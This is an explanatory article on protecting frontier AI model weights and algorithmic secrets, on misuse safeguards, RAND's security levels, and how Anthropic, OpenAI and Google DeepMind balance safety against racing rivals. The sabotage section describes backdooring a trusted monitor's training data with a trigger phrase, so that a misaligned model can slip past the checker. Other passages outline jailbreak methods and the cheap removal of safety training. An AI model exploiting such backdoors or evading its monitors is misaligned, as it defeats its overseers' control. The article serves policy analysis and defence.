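# Protection against weight theft and misuse when AI developers race

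## What developers protect, and against whom

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They compete to release new models quickly. A criminal or hostile state with free use of these models could do serious harm, for example by using them to find flaws in software or answer questions about dangerous pathogens. Developers therefore guard their models against theft, try to keep users from getting dangerous help from them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Many experts, and some of the companies, say this protection falls short of what the dangers require. People disagree about whether a developer in a race should accept the shortfall.

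### Weights

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, software runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the answers improve. The final weights hold everything the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them from theft.

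RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they cost so much to produce and so little to use. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for every thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) that a finished model handles. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides computers, the thief needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but an engineer can memorize it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. The thief can then run the model anywhere, and the developer can neither monitor it nor get it back. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

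The weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company owns. Few people need to read the whole file, so a developer can lock it behind an interface that returns only answers. The file runs to terabytes, which makes copying slow and conspicuous. Its size offers limited protection, however, because a smaller copy, rounded to four bits per number, can still perform well, and for some designs a quarter of the file might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

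A stolen copy also comes without most of its safeguards. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Account monitoring no longer works either, since the thief has no account. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but further training can erode it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, lists simple modifications of the model among the known ways around safeguards. Researchers are trying to make refusals so hard to remove that doing so would take something closer to training the model again.

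### Algorithmic insights

A rival can gain a great deal from a developer's algorithmic insights, even without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include the transformer, which is the design behind modern language models, and the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Such advances add up. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

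Insights are scattered across source code, internal documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Many are short, and participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing insights. The earlier RAND list for weights lacks six of them, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation and learning from former employees. Their experts ranked human spying and careless talk above every technical threat.

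Stolen weights give a thief a working model the same day. A stolen insight is a better way of building models, which can improve several generations of them, but only for someone who already has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A developer can put weights in something like a vault, but protecting insights means letting each researcher know only part of the whole, and strict limits get in the way of ordinary research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its insights. Protecting weights also helps protect insights, because whoever has the weights can work out some of the techniques that produced them.

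### Five levels of security

How secure a company's weights are depends on who is trying to steal them, so RAND based its security scale on types of attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help a thief reach the weights. These fall into nine categories, ranging from hostile code and stolen passwords to tampering with suppliers, bribery and armed break-in. The list also includes distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers without accessing its weights.

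The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each of five categories of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the target had only basic security. The researchers placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it counters. The experts judged eight methods feasible for states but not for amateurs, professional hackers or criminal gangs, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those methods.

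Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one category of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
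| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary office security. For example, staff need a second proof of identity besides a password, and the company logs who opens the weights. RAND considers this adequate only against the most trivial attackers.

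At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and has an outside firm try to break in before it considers the system secure. SL2 does not address the threat from the company's own employees, who are among the biggest remaining risks.

At SL3, the developer must also assume that the attacker may be an insider, so even authorised researchers can work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. In one version, researchers can run any code next to the weights but can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model, and fifty working together would need 20 months. Because a thief may not need the whole file, RAND advises setting such limits as though the model were at least ten times smaller.

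At SL4 the developer enforces the critical rules in hardware rather than trusting software to do it. For instance, cables with very little bandwidth can limit the total data leaving the protected machines in a year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto decisions about products and offices.

SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in use, and nobody may work on the system alone. RAND is more guarded about this level than about the lower ones, whose systems "can likely thwart" their attackers. It says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. State-proof security is another name for roughly this level. In 2024 nobody could yet reach it, and some of the necessary technology might take five years to develop.

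Each security level describes an outcome, and the measures listed for it are estimates of what would achieve that outcome. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software defences still loses its weights if someone bribes the right engineer or finds a forgotten second copy. The scale does not specify which level a particular model needs, because that depends on what the model can do and whether people can get the same abilities elsewhere.

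### Misuse safeguards

None of this stops a person who opens an account and asks the model for help with a crime. Developers use misuse safeguards for that. Before release, they can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, partly by showing it examples of known tricks for getting around refusals. Once the model is in use, they can run classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. They can also limit who has access to the most sensitive abilities, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and close suspicious accounts.

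A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that was scarce in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, which makes it much more valuable to an attacker than one that works for only a single request.

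Bengio and colleagues describe layering safeguards because each one has known weaknesses. A request then has to get past an input filter, the model's own refusal, an output filter and a monitor that checks the conversation. But filters use extra computing power, and strict monitoring can shut out legitimate safety researchers.

### Evaluations and if-then policies

How strong these protections need to be depends on what the model can do, which developers do not know in advance. They find out by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers might compare how far novices get in planning a biological attack with and without the model. The difference between the two groups is the model's uplift, the help it gives beyond the tools people already have.

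Companies have promised to act on the results, generally in the form "if a model can do X, we must do Y". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, frontier developers agreed to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them. The commitments can apply even when a danger is unproven. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

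Anthropic adopted an early policy of this kind in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to a summary in the policy archive AGORA (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*), ASL-2 was the standard for the company's models at the time, and ASL-3 was the standard for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 combines misuse safeguards with stronger protection of the weights. Anthropic first applied it to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company has since moved to a third version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

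ASL-3 is easy to confuse with SL3. SL3 is defined by which thieves a company's defences would stop, while ASL-3 is a package of measures that Anthropic's policy required once a model reached certain abilities.

### The safety margin

A safety margin is how far protection exceeds what a danger requires. It is thin when protection barely meets that requirement and negative when protection falls short.

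Protection against theft depends on how the strongest attacker the defences would probably stop compares with the strongest one likely to try. The security levels are unevenly spaced. An attacker at the top level can spend up to a hundred times as much as one at the level below, so a company at SL4 is still far from SL5.

The margin of safety against misuse is the gap between the effort needed to get past the safeguards and the effort that the people they are meant to stop can make. A filter that only a skilled team could beat, after weeks of work, has a wide margin against a lone novice but may have no margin against a well-funded group.

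Evaluations also have a margin, which is how far the evidence from testing exceeds what the release decision requires. The margin is wide if testers tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability and the model still scored far below the threshold. If the score is just below the threshold, a small error in the test could hide that the model has crossed it. If the developer releases the model before the tests are finished, the margin is negative, regardless of the later results.

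Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. Evaluations in March show that the model crosses a threshold for biological weapons, so the company's policy requires a new classifier. The engineers expect to finish it on 15 May, 17 days before the release. But the classifier blocks too many harmless questions, and fixing it takes six weeks, until 26 June. If the company can postpone the release until then, it loses 25 days of sales. If it cannot, perhaps because a rival is launching the same week, it releases the model with the old filter, and for 25 days protection is weaker than its policy requires.

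Weights need protection before release, from the end of training, when the file first exists and researchers begin to work with it. Security added on release day is too late to prevent theft before then. A classifier that starts running on 26 June covers every request from then on, but a thief who copied the weights on 10 June still has them.

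## The case for securing models before making them more capable

A developer can replace a weak filter but cannot recall a stolen model, so some people conclude that developers should not build a model they cannot yet protect. They say this holds even for a company hurrying to stay ahead of a less careful rival, because the rival can steal the model.

### How theft erases a lead

American companies often justify their speed by saying they need to stay ahead of China. A company that is well ahead can also slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that this reasoning fails if China can steal the model. The theft would leave the companies with "no lead to burn on safety and alignment", where alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.

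Harjas most fears the theft of a superhuman automated researcher, an AI system that does AI research better than people do. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, had the same fear in *Situational Awareness*, his long essay on the future of AI. He expected such systems to improve AI so fast that they would cause an "intelligence explosion". If China stole the weights just beforehand, it could start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind until then. The United States and China would then be racing, and neither could risk stopping for safety. Aschenbrenner thought a country with a lead of one or two years could spend, say, six extra months on alignment research, but one with a lead of only one or two months would have no time to spare.

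As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer is 18 months ahead, with an 80 percent chance that a rival steals its model and closes the gap. Its average lead is then 3.6 months. A security programme that shortens the lead by three months but halves the chance of theft raises the average to 9 months. If the chance of theft is only 10 percent, the same programme lowers the average from 16.2 months to about 14.3. The argument therefore holds only if theft is likely and a stolen model would close most of the gap, which requires the rival to have enough chips to run it at scale.

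Past thefts by states are part of the case that model weights are likely to be stolen. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, described one such theft in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Chinese hackers obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach others, although the US government had strong reason to protect a design that had cost more than $50 billion. Ladish also described how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers without state backing, tricked its way into the chipmaker Nvidia and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

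Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, well short of the security needed to stop a state. The position looks similar almost three years later. The Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

Palisade removed the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model, for a few hundred dollars, so a developer's success in aligning a model would not stop a thief from misusing it. A thief would probably also be careless. Getting useful work safely out of a model that might be misaligned takes a lot of caution, and Ladish doubted that a group under enough pressure to steal a model would be that careful.

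### The incentive problem

Companies have reason to guard their weights because the weights are valuable. Ladish thought this might motivate a company to reach SL3, or in some cases SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he cited RAND's estimate that the research might take five years. A company that made this investment would fall behind rivals that did not. He called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which each company gains by neglecting something they all need.

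He was still hopeful. Unlike alignment, he said, security needs no new fundamental science, and people already know how to protect many of the separate parts of a computer system. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen in two years. He thought every company still needed a reason to finish securing its systems, and he looked to a partnership with government to provide one.

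### Stopping until models are secure, or locking them down to win

People who accept the argument disagree about what to do. Harjas thinks America should not let its companies push the frontier until they are secure against states. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, also opposed advancing frontier models faster, and listed fixing security among the preconditions for doing so. Postponing a release would not meet this demand, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends.

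Aschenbrenner wanted security for the opposite reason, so that America could keep racing and win. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his essay, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. His chapter on locking down the laboratories called for isolated data centres guarded like military bases and staff with security clearances. He did not think companies could do this alone, and cited a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want Washington to treat the companies' security as a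 national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Protecting algorithmic secrets came first in this plan. Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4's weights would help China little, but researchers were already discovering methods that later models would depend on. He estimated that stealing those methods would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. By comparison, he thought American limits on chip exports raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold.

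Aschenbrenner drew a precedent from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, and with no published figure to correct the mistake, the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believed this choice doomed the German bomb.

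Aschenbrenner responded to the complaint that strict security would slow research by arguing that America would do better to work at 90 percent of its current speed and keep its advantage than to have everything stolen. He also expected the government to impose a security crackdown eventually, and thought it would hurt much more if companies had to build their security from nothing.

The two positions differ on what to do when a dangerous model is ready before the security is. Harjas has already chosen to wait. Aschenbrenner thought the options then would be to press ahead, in effect handing superintelligence to China, or to wait and risk losing the lead. He wanted security work to start early enough to avoid that choice. If the Financial Times reported their security levels correctly, the companies did not start early enough, and anyone who holds his view today may have to choose.

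### How the forecast of leaks has held up

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to China within 12 to 24 months. AGI is roughly a system that can do the mental work of a skilled person. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and the publicly known cases of spying do not show whether he was right.

The clearest case predates the forecast. Around 2022 and 2023 a Google engineer named Ding stole AI code by pasting it into a notes application on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDF files. A court has since convicted him, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee over a hidden audio recorder. The accused is a Saudi national, according to the Department of Justice's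 *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), so the case does little to confirm a forecast about China.

Some observers think the forecast has already come true, or nearly so. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article that counts Chinese spies' targeting of AI companies among the predictions that have come true. But spies can target a company without getting its key breakthroughs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. That claim is hard to check. Ladish pointed out that most of the targets named in leaked records of the US National Security Agency never appear in public reports of hacking. A lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, but for the same reason the forecast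 could be wrong without anyone being able to show it.

Jamie Harris, in *How did Leopold do?* (2026), had Anthropic's model Claude check the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay against evidence up to March 2026. Security was still about as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had described, but he had not foreseen that China would innovate independently or that open models would do well. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written with AI help, marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give America a lasting advantage. It puts the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best closed models and credits DeepSeek with real advances in design. On this view, securing the laboratories "buys time, not denial". One commenter disputed the grade, arguing that open models were much too far behind to make the race less urgent.

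China's AI progress has explanations other than theft. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation is hard to justify, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. Anthropic gave distillation more weight in 2026, blaming it and the evasion of chip export controls for letting Chinese laboratories follow so closely. It said that action on both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

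Aschenbrenner was right that security would stay weak, but the leak remains unproven. The evidence also weakens his case for a lockdown, because a company could guard its weights and methods perfectly and still lose much of its lead to distillation and independent research.

### Sabotage

Some AI safety researchers argue that sabotage may be easier than stealing a model's weights, and that it could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A thief has to get a very large file out of the developer's network, and developers can limit outgoing traffic tightly because the results of most experiments are small. Incoming traffic, which a saboteur could use to get something harmful in, is harder to limit because training takes huge amounts of outside data.

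Suppose a developer suspects that its most capable model is misaligned, so it uses a weaker, trusted model to check everything the stronger one does. A saboteur slips examples into the checker's training data that teach it to approve any action containing a certain phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that takes effect only when something triggers it. A misaligned model would already be trying to get past the checker, so it could use the backdoor from inside the developer's network once it found the phrase or received it from the saboteur.

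A well-aligned model might be an even easier target, because its developer would probably put fewer controls around it. The saboteur would need only to change one running copy's aims, through further training or a jailbreak, and then let it act. Palisade's work on Llama 2 suggests that the retraining could be cheap. But Palisade already had the weights, whereas a saboteur would first have to alter or instruct a copy inside a guarded network.

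A state that wants to win the race would rather steal a working copy of a rival's model than make that model go rogue, since a rogue model might harm everyone. People who make the sabotage argument accept this, but still expect sabotage to become the bigger danger as theft gets harder. They base this on reasoning about networks and incentives rather than on a known attack of this kind. If they are right, SL5 is not enough, because RAND's levels describe protection against theft, and a company could prevent theft and still lose control of its model through sabotage.

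### When only one developer holds back

The argument is weakest when applied to one company acting alone, and some companies have policies against restraint that rivals do not share. A state needs to steal from only one company near the frontier. Suppose five companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 83 percent. Making one company impossible to rob lowers that chance only to 76 percent, while cutting the risk at all five to 5 percent lowers it to 23 percent. Ladish conceded that even if a few companies put everything into security, others probably would not, and "we'll still be in a pretty bad place."

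One company's restraint can still do some good. If the leader delays building its next model, thieves can only steal a weaker one. Security below SL5 also reduces the number of groups able to steal a model. This matters because a criminal gang might sell a stolen model to anyone, while a powerful state has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists.

The fuller reply is that restraint should be a rule for everyone, because a 10 percent slowdown may ruin a company that accepts it alone but does not change the order of the companies if they all accept it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to set security requirements for developers. It also supports pacing frontier development through collective action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Anthropic's chief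 executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed legislation and has described steps that Anthropic is taking on its own.

An American rule would not bind China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". That is plausible for testing rules and modest delays, but a halt until developers reach SL5 could last years. If Chinese developers are three to six months behind and can keep improving their models without American ones to copy, they would pass the Americans without stealing anything.

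A halt might be shorter if companies did not have to reach SL5 before resuming. Aschenbrenner thought China had not yet begun its most extreme spying, so security only had to stay ahead of what China was actually attempting. How much of its lead America would lose in a halt also depends on why Chinese laboratories are so close. If they rely heavily on distilling American models, they would slow down when the Americans stopped. But if they rely mainly on their own research, America could safely halt for long only if China agreed to halt too.

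## The case for keeping pace with rivals under partial protection

Anthropic and some independent AI safety researchers think a careful company should usually keep building models near the frontier and protect them as well as its resources allow. They expect that if it stopped, less careful rivals would continue the race.

### What a careful company loses by stopping

The fullest written statement of this view is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all AI developers. If one paused to build better safeguards while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely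 enough to prepare for.

The argument for staying in the race depends on how much a careful company reduces its rivals' risk. In an invented example, three careless companies each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careful one has a 2 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 16 percent, and it falls only to 14.3 percent if the careful company stops. But if the careful company stays and gets its rivals to copy its safeguards, cutting each rival's risk to 4 percent, the total falls to 13.3 percent. To make up for the risk it adds, the careful company has to bring each rival's risk below about 4.4 percent. If it has less influence than that, or makes its rivals hurry, it should stop.

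Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, believes the influence is strong and calls it a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

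Some evidence supports this effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and some companies have since added classifiers against biological weapons, according to Anthropic. The classifiers are better evidence than the policies, because a company can copy a policy without becoming safer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead others to improve their practices. A company could therefore keep some of this influence while letting another company advance the frontier.

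Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a more responsible company should often not pause. One reason is that a pause may not persuade anyone. While the evidence of danger is still ambiguous, outsiders may think the company is raising a false alarm, and its competitors may find it easier to raise money and hire. A company that could win the race is also more believable when it asks everyone to slow down. These reasons are weaker if a company is far ahead, or if governments are close to acting and a pause might persuade them to do so.

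Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, similarly thinks that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone. At the cost Ladish estimated, the company would give up much of its research, and a state could still steal a rival's model that was almost as good. The benefit is much larger for a company with a long lead, because thieves could find no comparable model elsewhere.

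### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic used to promise much more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. If a model needed ASL-3 protection and the company could not provide it immediately, it had to find a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that failed, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable as that one until its security was good enough. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states.

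Anthropic's old promise had an exception in a footnote, though the company now describes the promise as one it made regardless of what other developers did. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In 2023 the exception was narrower and covered only an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The analysis faults Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise to pause was binding.

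Version 2.2 had itself weakened the policy in May 2025 by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers. Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Until then, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND expects SL3 to stop disgruntled employees with real access, so a company can meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

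Anthropic's reason was that ASL-3 addresses the danger of many people getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view those employees added little to the risk. But one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. The argument therefore depends on such a leak being much less likely than a universal jailbreak. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a released model that same month.

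### Why the company rewrote the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which it has since revised four times. It gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests of dangerous abilities were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders that the risk was high. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the government action it had hoped for was coming slowly. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models, SL5 being the clearest example. Anthropic could have solved the last problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

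Another reason, which Williams and Freund describe, is that Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because crossing one would force it to pay for very expensive safeguards or pause. A misleading conclusion could hide the danger from everyone else. A company that can admit a model is dangerous without having to stop may report the danger more honestly, but it may also go on building the model.

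Before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not match them. The policy now starts with weaker future safeguards, and Anthropic promises to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or its rivals strengthen theirs too. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, including its ASL-3 protections.

### Two columns of safeguards

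The new policy contains a table with two columns of safeguards. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other lists what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The main entries for weapons and automated research are:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better, including classifiers, access controls and rewards for finding jailbreaks | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous by using or stealing the model; guard against opportunistic theft |
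| Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups; security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research new forms of security, log all critical development work, test alignment, search for jailbreaks and publish externally reviewed reports | Make the case for users backed by leading states and for malicious insiders, including the chief executive; security roughly at SL4 |

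For known weapons, Anthropic's own plan is close to its recommendation for the industry, and it expects to meet both. At the two higher thresholds, it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry but does not commit itself to any RAND level. Neither the plan nor the recommendation includes a RAND level for the fourth threshold, which covers misaligned models with access to sensitive systems.

In its own plan for automated research, Anthropic promises to work on security but not to reach a particular level of it. Anthropic says it had launched its experimental security projects by April 2026. It also wanted its own staff and software to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programmes, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as complete in October, almost three months early. These results support setting goals that a company can reach, but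 they do not show how far Anthropic still is from SL4.

Even the industry recommendation, SL4, is one level below state-proof security. RAND designed SL4 to withstand states' routine operations, but a state would probably make stealing a model that could automate AI research a top priority. Anthropic qualifies the recommendation by saying that security should be strong enough to stop the most capable attackers outside a credible safety agreement. Developers inside the agreement would not need to guard against theft by one another. SL4 might therefore be enough if the most capable states joined, but it would probably be too little if China stayed out.

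The case for keeping pace also depends heavily on when a model crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will judge that a model has crossed it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also judge the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a combined measure of computing power and better methods had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

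In July 2026, version 3.4 clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count as a doubling, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. If new ideas become harder to find and AI makes up the difference, models could be doing most of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as they could not replace the whole staff.

The table has no threshold for hacking. The old policy had no formal one either, but it listed hacking as an ability under assessment. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped hacking without explanation, and they guess that Anthropic had come to think it unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

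### Three situations in which rivals matter

In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which its competitors' position or conduct would commit it to do more.

If the developer has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has made that case or no longer believes its lead is significant. A company nine months ahead that needed two years to reach SL4 would therefore wait less than nine months and then continue without SL4.

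A different promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then do at least as much to reduce risk as those competitors do, and delay its own work until it can. The promise does not apply if even one of them fails to contain the risk.

In the last situation, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything.

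Anthropic has not committed to delay in the situation people worry about most, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It has also made no such commitment for a model that can help develop novel biological weapons but has not crossed the automated-research threshold. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still pause at any time, as it spelled out in version 3.1, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but the decision would fall to its executives when commercial pressure is greatest.

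### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have competitor clauses too. In April 2025, OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

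In May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework because a model called Astra had come close to the critical threshold for hacking.

Google DeepMind took a position closer to Anthropic's in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry because they would do much less good if only one company used them. It also said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other developers did.

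OpenAI's clause lets a company lower its safeguards from a high standard, while Anthropic's appendix describes when it will raise its own from a lower one. Under OpenAI's conditions, the company must stay more protective than its careless rival, so it cannot abandon its safeguards altogether. But how far it can lower them still depends on the rival. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, and a second lowers its own to just above that level. A third company with the same kind of clause can then point to two competitors with weak safeguards. Raising safeguards again is harder, at least under Anthropic's terms, because its promise to match competitors applies only once all the relevant ones are careful.

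### Whether the argument restrains anyone

Any company in a race can believe that its rivals are worse, and if they all do, they all keep going, including those that are wrong. Clauses that depend on other companies' conduct can fail even when everyone is sincere. For example, two developers may each be willing to wait for better security if the other does, but such a clause doesn't require them to wait when neither has strong evidence of the other's intentions.

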